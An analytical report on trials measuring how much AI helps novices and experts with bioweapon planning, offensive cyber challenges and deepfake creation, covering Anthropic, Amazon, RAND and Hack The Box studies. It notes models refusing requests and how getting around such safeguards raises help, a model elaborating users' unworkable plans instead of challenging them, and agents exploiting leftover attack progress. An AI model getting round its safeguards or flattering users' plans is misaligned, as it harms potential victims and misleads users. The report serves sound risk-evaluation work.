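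Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On the virology test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. On the pathogen test, the figures were 41.3%, 31.0% and 10.4%. In molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90. The experts also worked without AI, so the comparison doesn't show what an expert could do with the same models.

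The gap between novices with and without AI is better evidence, because both groups had the same amount of time. Its main weakness is that six of the eight sets depend on ten people, some of whom may have been unusually good at using AI. Zhang and colleagues mention that some participants in the study had experience testing models or writing prompts.

AI made no clear difference on the design exercise, where the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task one of reading rather than searching. If so, much of AI's benefit elsewhere may have come from helping people find the right information. This evidence is thin because only about 15 people took the exercise and its instructions accidentally left out a required section.

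Active Site's laboratory trial used models from the same period and found at most a modest benefit. The tasks and participants were different, so we can't attribute the whole gap between the two results to the difficulty of physical work. Still, Zhang and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. Their study never required participants to use tacit knowledge, and the researchers acknowledge that laboratory work remains an open question.

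### When the user is the bottleneck

On most of the task sets with data, the best model alone outperformed novices using AI. The models answered the multiple-choice questions in one attempt, whereas the novices had hours, a choice of models and internet access.

| Task set | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
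| Pathogen test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

A participant could have pasted each question into a model and copied out the answer. If the model would have been right and the participant was wrong, the correct answer was available but the participant didn't obtain or use it. They may have asked only part of the question, chosen the wrong model's answer or rejected a correct one. On the molecular biology test, novices scored about half of what the best model scored alone. Their use of the model, rather than the model's knowledge, therefore limited their scores.

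Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this in participants' notes. About 83% of those with AI tried to check its answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking an answer can lead to a worse one if the person checking knows much less than the model, though checking is normally sensible.

The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to the novices, because researchers identified that model afterwards, while participants had to choose without knowing which was best. Novices matched the average model on the pathogen test and beat every model on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam result calls for some caution, because a few participants found questions posted online and the researchers stopped collecting exam data early.

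If users are the bottleneck, they could gain more from the same models by deferring to them more often, but only if the models are usually right. In Active Site's cloning task, many participants probably went wrong because they trusted the model. A test question also comes with everything needed to answer it, while someone running a project has to work out what to ask, so a person who is a hindrance in a test can still be indispensable in a project.

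### Creating a plan and improving one

A planning trial leaves more of this work to the participant. The largest public example is a July 2026 Amazon study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It tested a model with 527 non-experts before the model's release. For three of the four weapon types, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. Each participant received a fictional scenario and wrote a plan.

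The study had three groups. The control group planned for one day with only the internet, and the AI group planned for one day with the model. The crossover group planned with the internet on the first day and then used the model to revise its plans on the second.

This design measures two kinds of help. Gupta and colleagues compared the AI group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups to see whether the model helped people create a plan. They also compared the crossover group's second-day plans with its own first-day plans to see whether the model helped people improve one. The two kinds of help can differ because someone starting a plan may need structure, while someone revising a draft needs its faults pointed out. For at least one type of weapon, plans were significantly better in one comparison and significantly worse in the other.

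In the second comparison, the crossover group had both AI and another day to think, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the group's improvement might have come from the extra day. A fourth group that spent the second day revising with only the internet would have separated the two effects.

Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Technical experts judged accuracy, completeness and each stage's chance of success, and specialists in terrorism or security judged the practical side. When two graders disagreed widely, another expert also graded the plan.

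Gupta and colleagues counted a result as "material uplift" only if at least one measure improved in both comparisons. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and equal to at least 10% of the measure's scale. Only the radiological plans met these criteria.

| Type of weapon | AI-assisted plans with instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
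|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model's instruction received almost the same ratings for chemical and radiological plans, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count as uplift. Highly rated instruction therefore doesn't guarantee uplift, and neither does a high benchmark score.

The three negative results are weaker evidence than the positive one because the rule is better at preventing false alarms than at catching dangerous models. A model could be very good at creating plans and still not meet the rule because it didn't improve existing ones. The groups were also fairly small once divided by weapon type. With about 45 people compared with 90, a true difference of half a standard deviation would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only about three-quarters of the time, and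 the correction for multiple tests lowers that further.

### Anthropic's trials of novices and experts

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. The company reports its trials in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The trials can be roughly compared over time, although their participants, tasks and thresholds have changed.

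| Model | Participants | Result with the model | Developer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Novices | 2.53 times the control group's score | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | PhD-level experts | 1.97 times the control group's score, with 5.8 critical failures out of 18 | Above 2 times, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures |
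| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | PhD-level biologists | 4.3 critical failures out of 18 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures |

In the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% of the available marks and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53.

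That ratio compares the groups' average marks, not the number of people who succeeded, so it is not a risk ratio. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, which means that by the strictest standard nobody in either group succeeded. A plan can earn most of the marks and still be useless because of a single critical error.

The control group also averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4, and no model could have reached the fivefold threshold. The measured ratio was 2.53, but the trial was too small to show that the true ratio is below 2.8. Each average had a margin of 13 points, and whether those margins are standard deviations or 95% confidence limits, the plausible range for the ratio extends well above 2.8.

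For Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task, and the ratio was 1.97. In an earlier trial of the same expert task, Opus 4 had a ratio of 1.82 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of 1.32. Opus 4's ratio from the trial with different people and a different task isn't comparable with 1.97, so it doesn't show that the newer model helped less.

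Even those comparisons depend on the control groups. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, compared with two in the earlier trial, and the control group did better than the earlier one. Anthropic therefore compared each model with the control group from its own trial. Comparing Opus 4.5 with the earlier control group would have given a ratio of about 2.4, above the threshold of 2, but that ratio would have included the benefit of the two extra days.

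Anthropic repeated the virology task for Mythos Preview. The 12 people who used the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The model working alone averaged 4.0 over five runs. Like the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, these biologists seem to have added little on average to what the model could write without them.

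Average scores for this trial are less certain. Some accounts give 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the control group, but the card's written results report critical failures instead of averages. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives the control group's score on the same chart as 0.27. Dividing 0.64 by the two control scores gives ratios of about 1.7 and 2.4, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold Anthropic used for Opus 4.5. The control group also had only six members, so its average would be imprecise even if the sources agreed.

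Mythos Preview's 4.3 critical failures would have met the earlier threshold of fewer than 4.5. By then Anthropic had lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying that the task concerned a known, published procedure. It had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that the old threshold was very conservative and might change. Still, changing a threshold shortly before a model would have met it makes the results harder to trust.

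There is a reasonable case for the stricter number, because protocols can improve a great deal on average and still almost always contain at least one failure. If all 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 4.5 failures would mean that only about one protocol in 180 had none. With an average of 1.8, about 15% would have none. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

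### From a score to a safeguard

Developers use judgment in applying these thresholds. Opus 4 scored within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company still released it with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. Outside experts had also tested the model and found substantially increased risk in parts of the process. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical backgrounds, and it considered that uncertainty enough reason to add the protections.

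Anthropic calls a test of this kind a "rule-out" evaluation. A low score can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score only means that the test can no longer rule that ability out. The results of the expert trial for Opus 4.5 fell just short of both thresholds, and Anthropic kept the existing protections without adding the next level.

Anthropic has a lower biological and chemical threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. To judge Mythos Preview against them, more than a dozen experts questioned the model and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and this matched Anthropic's benchmark for the lower threshold. At least a third of the experts would have had to give it a 4 to signal the higher threshold, and none did.

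In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists used the model to write plans for catastrophic scenarios. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much better because of the model. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated a user's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. The protocol trial had missed its benchmark by a wide margin, so Anthropic must have relied more on the experts' ratings and the model's other results when it made the judgement about the lower threshold.

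Such judgements affect who can use a model. Anthropic (2026) released its next large model as both Claude Fable 5, which blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, but it still limits the model to vetted organisations because of its abilities in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

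In response to its radiological result, Amazon added training examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. It then repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This shows that the safeguards reduced the help that cooperative study participants received, though people determined to get around a filter may have more success.

Trials with experts are slow and expensive to repeat for every release. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic's finding on the higher threshold depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. When new versions arrive every few months, developers will be tempted to rely on small groups or on results from an earlier model.

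### Plans that nobody carries out

Critics can object that all these decisions rest on a capability nobody has observed, and Gupta and colleagues accept this as their most basic limitation. Their graders estimated how likely each plan was to work, but nobody could ethically test the estimates, so their accuracy is unknown. For biological plans made with the model, the most sceptical panel put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, compared with 21% for radiological plans. The researchers compared these figures with how often real attempts had succeeded, which gives some context but doesn't test the plans.

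A plan's grade may overstate what its writer could do. Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists, though the writing was slightly less clear. The extra length might impress someone grading a plan, whereas it can't improve a multiple-choice score. Graders may also recognise a chatbot's style even when they aren't told who used one. Marking parts of a plan separately can also hide a fatal mistake. Active Site gave participants credit for the right materials, although many had an unworkable cloning plan.

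Grades can also be too pessimistic about what participants could do in practice. Participants in a planning trial never find out what would have gone wrong, whereas someone doing the practical work sees when a step fails and can ask for help. Some critical failures on paper would therefore be temporary in practice, but others would remain because the person couldn't identify the cause or couldn't do the work even with correct instructions.

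In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations. It warned in the Opus 4.5 card that success in writing a protocol may correlate poorly with success in carrying it out, and added for Mythos Preview that a significant gap would remain even after a perfect protocol. The company has used a probabilistic model to estimate real risk from trial scores, but this model requires its own assumptions about practical skill.

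The objection applies most strongly to treating 2.53 or 1.97 as the factor by which a model increases the danger, and less to using the trials as a reason for caution. A developer deciding whether to restrict detailed help with pathogens doesn't need proof that a novice could finish the work, because the restriction affects most users little and wrongly allowing such help could do great harm. Claiming that a model is safe requires better evidence. It is somewhat reassuring if people with AI keep making basic mistakes on paper, but less so as models learn to write better protocols.

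Researchers could use harmless tasks to test how well the grades given to written protocols predict whether they work. They could ask people to write protocols, have experts grade them and then have other people carry them out. If protocols with high grades worked much more often than those with low grades, developers could use grades to estimate the chance of success. If they didn't, rising grades would mainly show that models were getting better at satisfying graders.

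## What happened in cyber trials when AI went from adviser to operator?

In computer security, researchers can safely let people attempt a whole attack by building a network solely for them to break into. Participants prove they succeeded by finding a piece of text, called a flag, hidden in the network. In one trial, AI chatbots from 2025 made no clear difference to how many people finished. A few months later, some of the same researchers gave the challenges to AI agents, which solved every one in under an hour.

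### Trials with chatbots

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that Meta ran in 2024 with 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security (breaking into systems), and the others had technical jobs but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge without AI and then an hour on a similar one with Llama 3 405B, a Meta model. With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. None of the non-experts completed every phase. Because everyone used AI second, practice from the first hour could also have raised the later scores.

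The UK AISI later commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the trial tested 157 people, half with AI and half without. Some were novices. Others were "technical" participants, who included people with some cybersecurity background but no expert attackers. The AI group used then-leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on three complete attacks, each a chain of steps.

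Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimated uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant for either group.

A real 18-point gain would matter a great deal, but this trial was too small to confirm one. If AI raised novices' success from 20% to 38%, researchers would need about 95 novices in each group to detect the difference 80% of the time. RAND had fewer than 80 people in each half of the trial, even with both tiers combined.

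The comparison between the tiers is even less certain, because it depends on two imprecise estimates. If the tiers were equal in size, the 13-point gap between 18 and 5 would have a margin of error of nearly 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues call the gap limited evidence that AI helps novices more.

The pattern was similar for speed. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences weren't significant either. The comparison covers only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, including them would have lowered the AI group's average speed and hidden part of the benefit.

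The results for the harder chains provide little evidence about uplift, but they show that most people with access to a 2025 chatbot could not complete a long attack in eight hours.

### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the attack. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

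The two kinds of help can produce the same result at the first step and very different results by the last. Suppose an attack has four steps, and people without AI have a 50% chance of completing each one. The table shows the share who would get past each step if AI raised that chance to 75%, either at the first step only or at all four.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
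| No AI | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| AI helps at step 1 only | 75% | 38% | 19% | 9% |
| AI helps at every step | 75% | 56% | 42% | 32% |

If AI helps only at the first step, the AI group stays 1.5 times as successful throughout, but if it helps at every step, the advantage grows to about five times. Changes in the ratio along the chain therefore give researchers some evidence of where AI helped. The evidence isn't conclusive, because AI may bring weaker people to the later steps, as it may have done in the Active Site cloning task. Their failures would then hide some of the help that AI gave with execution.

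*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) gives a detailed account of an undergraduate with years of experience running computer systems but none in hacking. Over almost a year, she worked on competition challenges with software that lets a language model operate security tools. The software helped mainly by giving her an overview and a structure at the beginning. Because the account covers only one student, who was also one of the paper's two authors, it is useful for understanding how AI might help but not for estimating how often it does.

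Onboarding matters for security even if few beginners finish, because people who would have given up in the first hour may keep trying, and some may learn. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise AI developers to concentrate on not enabling new would-be attackers, and companies to prepare for more persistent ones. They also want future measurements to focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

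### When the model refuses

Half of RAND's AI group had a model refuse at least one request. Of those people, 40% (about one in five of the whole AI group) needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down.

The trial therefore measured how much models with their safeguards in place helped people. This is the right way to estimate how much a public chatbot helps an ordinary user who accepts some of its refusals. It probably underestimates how much the same model could help someone who knows how to get around the safeguards or who, like Active Site's participants, has a version without the usual filters.

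Refusals can also distort comparisons between users. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a live hacking competition and found that 91% of refusals and similar safeguard errors occurred in conversations with people who had little or no experience of using AI for security work, though they made up just over half of the participants. If the same thing happened in RAND's trial, refusals may have reduced the measured uplift most for the least skilled people.

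### Novices and experts with the same adviser

Another study, from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, found a clearer difference between novices and experts, but on the narrower task of reverse engineering. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Defenders use it to examine malicious software, and attackers can use it to look for weaknesses.

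In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues recruited 24 self-classified novices and 24 self-classified experts. The novices averaged two years of experience and the experts six, so these novices were much less like beginners than the ones in Active Site's laboratory. Each person analysed two programs, one with AI and one without, and explained how they worked. Two graders scored each explanation from 0 to 8, and the researchers divided the score by the minutes taken.

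With AI, the novices' average rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a statistically significant increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded averages. The experts gained little. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, but with groups of 24, the test could easily have missed a meaningful difference.

The 98% figure describes the rate at which people earned points, so it doesn't mean that novices understood twice as much. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns all 8 in 100 minutes, though only the slower person has understood the whole program. Participants also couldn't run the programs or carry out an attack, so the study measured only one skill that an attacker may need.

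AI was especially good at recognising standard algorithms, which experts can often identify themselves. With AI, experts spent less time on several pieces of standard code but more time on some custom code, and their overall rate barely changed. In the O-ring model, help at one step is more useful to people who are good at the other steps. But experts can't gain much from help with a step they already do well, which may explain why the novices benefited more.

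Bad advice also wasted people's time. After the AI suggested a security flaw that didn't exist, three participants described it as real, and each spent more than three times the average time on that code. Participants who more often asked the AI to find flaws also tended to understand less, although some may have asked because they were already stuck. The models dated from 2024, so these error rates are a poor guide to current models.

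### The same challenges with agents

RAND's researchers returned to their challenges with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs. They published the results in June 2026, a month after the trial, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Using models available in April, the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and all the attempts together cost less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process froze.

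| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Novices and technical participants | An AI agent |
| AI models | Leading models of August 2025 and earlier, as chatbots | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, in an agent |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved all of them |
| Comparison without AI | Yes | No |

The trial tested whether people performed better with an adviser. The retest used the same challenges to test whether an agent could do the work with almost no help. No novices took part in the retest, but Sperisen and colleagues infer that a novice could get the same result because the instructions given to the agent contained no expertise.

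This inference is reasonable but untested. RAND's staff already had a working system, knew what a successful attack looked like and could tell when a process had frozen. A beginner might struggle with any of these, and Sperisen and colleagues accept that installing the agent may still daunt some people. They expect that obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because chatbots can explain the installation. To measure uplift, researchers would need to randomly assign novices to an agent or to ordinary internet access, and have those given the agent install it themselves.

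At least one of the agent's successes was also easier than it should have been. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved time and money. They warn that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. The leftover progress also gave this model a different starting position from the human participants. This is unlikely to explain the overall result, since another model had made that progress, but researchers should reset the target before every attempt if they want to compare times and costs.

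The change in results also has two possible causes, because RAND changed both the models and the way people used them. The newer models may have had more knowledge, and the agent could use it without waiting for a person. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test an older model as an agent and a newer one as a chatbot.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would almost quadruple in the nine months between August 2025, the date of the trial's newest models, and the publication of the results in May 2026. Two later models exceeded that trend. Because trials take months to run and analyse, the AI help they measure can be much weaker than the help available when people read the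 results.

### Assisting a person and replacing one

An early-2026 report by Bengio and colleagues found that AI could help with many steps of a cyberattack but couldn't reliably complete a long attack without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. But within months, agents were completing whole simulated attacks.

A person with an AI adviser still has to understand the advice, carry it out and notice what went wrong. An agent removes the need for those skills in the steps it completes, so an agent that works equally well for everyone helps the least skilled people most. Suppose an agent completes an attack on a practice network 90% of the time, whoever starts it. A novice who would succeed 2% of the time alone gains 88 percentage points, while a professional who would succeed 80% of the time alone gains only 10. An adviser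 might help the professional more than the novice, because the professional can act on its advice.

Tang and colleagues came closer than RAND to comparing the two roles with the same models. They studied 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. The participants could consult three Claude models through an assistant, and the researchers also ran agents based on those models on the same challenges.

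Before the competition, most participants said they expected to work with AI by trial and error, but during it they most often gave the AI the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When the AI suggested a command, the typical participant replied with the computer's output 23 seconds later, and participants explicitly rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Many of them were doing little more than copying text between the AI and the computer, which an agent can do faster.

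Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. An expert who reviewed some of the conversations found that strong players told the AI what they suspected and gave it the relevant results, while weaker players left out important information and then pursued the same wrong idea. The study had no control group without AI, so it doesn't show how much the assistant improved anyone's score. Players with more AI experience may also have been better at computing in general.

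The best agent, running alone with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95 in computing. Tang and colleagues conclude that people's poor instructions were often the bottleneck, and that an agent that writes its own instructions avoids this problem. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that, on biology questions, the best models often beat novices using AI.

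The comparison somewhat favors the agent, which was the best of 12 combinations of model and agent software and had up to three attempts at each challenge. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the same agent scored only 1,100 points. Scores also dropped sharply when Sonnet 4.5 ran in agents with more restricted tools. The quality of the model and its freedom to act both mattered, so both probably contributed to the change in results in RAND's retest.

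An agent's user can also improve their chances of success by paying for more computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* shows that seven models kept performing better on simulated attacks as the computing budget rose. Someone using a chatbot can't improve their chances this way, because they still have to read its answers and do the work themselves.

### Did the best teams gain most?

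*AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one of 36 challenges in a 72-hour competition in November 2025. It was published by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training. People supervised the agents, so the AI's role was between adviser and operator. The report found that the speed advantage of teams with AI agents was largest among elite teams. This appears to conflict with the idea that agents replace skill, because in that case weaker teams should gain more than stronger ones.

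| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

The best teams had the largest advantage in speed and the smallest in the number of challenges solved. AI can help a skilled team solve a challenge sooner even if the team could have solved it without AI. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. The solve rate is more relevant to who can carry out an attack at all, and it fits the idea that AI matters most where skill is scarce.

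But the teams chose whether to use AI, so neither column measures uplift. People who can set up an agent for a competition are probably more experienced or more committed than the average entrant. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none, which suggests that many were beginners or didn't try for long.

The 3.2 figure also depends on how Hack The Box calculated it. For each challenge, the company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate, then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human-only teams manage 40% and 1%. The ratios, 1.25 and 5, average about 3.1, even though AI teams solve only a third more challenges overall. Elsewhere in its report, Hack The Box gives overall solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7.

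If Hack The Box took the top 5% within each group, the elite comparison included only six AI teams. Accounts of the speed results also disagree. The company's report says AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. IT Brief adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than similar human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Different averaging methods might explain some of the disagreement, but the overall speed advantage is less certain than the headline suggests.

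Hack The Box sells training, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise that AI works best with skilled people. That is a reason to rely more on the solve rates than on the company's advice about staffing. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a later competition in which 17 of the top 25 teams had agents. Hack The Box accepts that this doesn't show that agents caused those teams' high rankings, because the strongest teams had already made AI part of their work.

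### Practice networks and defended ones

RAND's agents attacked systems that nobody was defending. In a well-run company, security staff may notice an intruder, block an account or disconnect a machine. An agent that tries hundreds of things until one works may do well on a practice network but quickly get caught on a real one. Practice networks can also leave out part of the attack. As of July 2026, AISI reported that exercises on its simulated networks started after the attacker had gained entry, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

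Sperisen and colleagues point out that defenders can use AI too, so tests of attack alone don't show which side benefits more. They recommend adding active defenders to future tests. That would make the tests more realistic but also more expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

The need for harder tests has since grown. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

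An AI's abilities to attack and to avoid detection may also improve at different rates. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that the model's overall cyber capability rose sharply and that it could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. But it scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as the 51% Irregular recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. An agent like this could replace much of an attacker's technical skill and still fail against a well-defended organisation.

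But many organisations are not well defended. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already break into many systems whose owners haven't fixed known flaws, or will very soon be able to. The same month, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a beginner had used AI agents to breach 14 companies.

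## What happened to media forgery when software replaced editing skill?

Making a convincing fake video of a real person used to require an actor to imitate the voice, a visual effects artist to alter the face, and an editor to match the lips to the sound. Generative software, which produces pictures, video or speech from examples or a written request, now does much of this work, and people call the results deepfakes. Like the agents in RAND's cyber retest, the software carries out the steps itself, so its user doesn't need to learn them. Amateurs already make fakes in large numbers, so researchers can study what limits forgers when editing skill no longer does.

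### Which skills the software supplies

In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023), Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues note that older methods of faking video relied on visual effects and computer animation, which took considerable expertise. Early machine-learning systems reduced the manual work but needed a lot of training data. One system that fitted President Obama's lips to new audio learned from nearly two million frames of his weekly addresses. By May 2026, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), software on ordinary consumer hardware could animate a face from a single image and clone a voice in real time.

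Software may already imitate voices better than the people it replaced. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 people and found that fakes with computer-generated voices were harder to recognise than the same fakes with a voice actor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another study in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

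Software has not replaced all of the editor's work. *A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring* (2026) describes a program that let people without film training make video stories they had thought were beyond them, but one participant still considered traditional editing tools essential for precision and polish. These stories were openly artificial, and a forger has more reason to care about polish because viewers have to believe the video is real.

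### What novices could make in two hours

Mehta and colleagues ran two studies, both with software that is now several generations old. They defined novices as people without direct expertise in making deepfakes. The abstract describes the participants as having advanced computer skills, but ten of the 39 people in the first study had taken only introductory computing courses. Another ten had taken several programming courses, 11 had studied machine learning and eight had studied visual effects. All were university students who could do basic editing or pick it up quickly.

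Each participant had two hours to make a video in which a member of the research team, Kevin, appeared to say a sentence he had never recorded. They received three hours of footage of Kevin facing the camera and a short clip of someone else saying the sentence. In the first study, they could use any tool they liked. In the second, the researchers invited the same people back, chose their tools and gave them tutorials.

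| Result | Any tool (39 people) | Chosen tools (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video and voice | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| Fake video only | 15.4% | None |
| Fake voice only | 10.2% | 31.0% |
| Neither | 51.3% | 10.4% |

The rise in the success rate from 23.1% to 58.6% may not be due entirely to better tools, because the figures come from two separate studies, not a randomised comparison. People in the second study had already spent two hours on the same task, and ten of the original 39 were missing. Their absence can't explain the whole rise, because if all ten had returned and failed, 17 of 39 people (44%) would still have succeeded. Practice could explain more of it. Neither study measures uplift, because neither had a group working without generative software.

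Mehta and colleagues conclude that the main difficulties were finding the right tool and getting it to work. Of the participants' 28 requests for help in the first study, half were about software that wouldn't run properly, four were about finding a tool and only two were about editing. People who had picked an unsuitable tool may not have known they needed help, like the laboratory novices who worked from a wrong plan. Still, the requests suggest that conventional editing had already stopped being the main obstacle for these students.

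Five examiners judged the finished fakes and identified every one as fake. In the first study, many faces were distorted and no voice sounded close to Kevin's. The fakes from the second study were better. All five examiners found them realistic with the sound off, but the voice only vaguely resembled Kevin's and the lips were slightly out of sync.

The perfect detection rate doesn't reliably show how well these videos would have fooled people online. The examiners knew they might see fakes, and the paper doesn't mention including any genuine videos, so someone who called every video fake would have scored 100%. The sentence Kevin appeared to speak also ended with "this is a Deepfake video".

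### One student and 443 viewers

In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) tested an amateur's fakes on a much larger audience. They asked a first-year undergraduate with no special training or equipment to quickly make deepfakes about invented scandals involving two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, using tools easily found online. Each of 443 people in Ireland then received one of the invented stories, as text, audio or video, along with true stories.

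*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that a student's deepfakes planted false memories. Among people who received only text, 6% said they remembered the invented event, compared with 14% of those who received audio or video fakes and 25% of those who received a better-quality fake. The student made the better fake with a paid service, without learning to edit.

The effect on voting was less consistent. Hedrih reports that the paid-service fake reduced people's willingness to vote for Harris by 23% and the audio fake reduced it by 31%, while the fakes about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. The largest reduction given in the paper's abstract is 20%, so these percentages are best treated as approximate. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text.

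The most polished fake created the most false memories but did not cause the largest drop in support for Harris. Support matters more than false memories to someone trying to influence an election. We can't estimate from one student's work what share of people could make such fakes, and two stories are too few to show when video helps. But the student clearly could make the fakes, so something else kept the student from changing opinions of McDonald.

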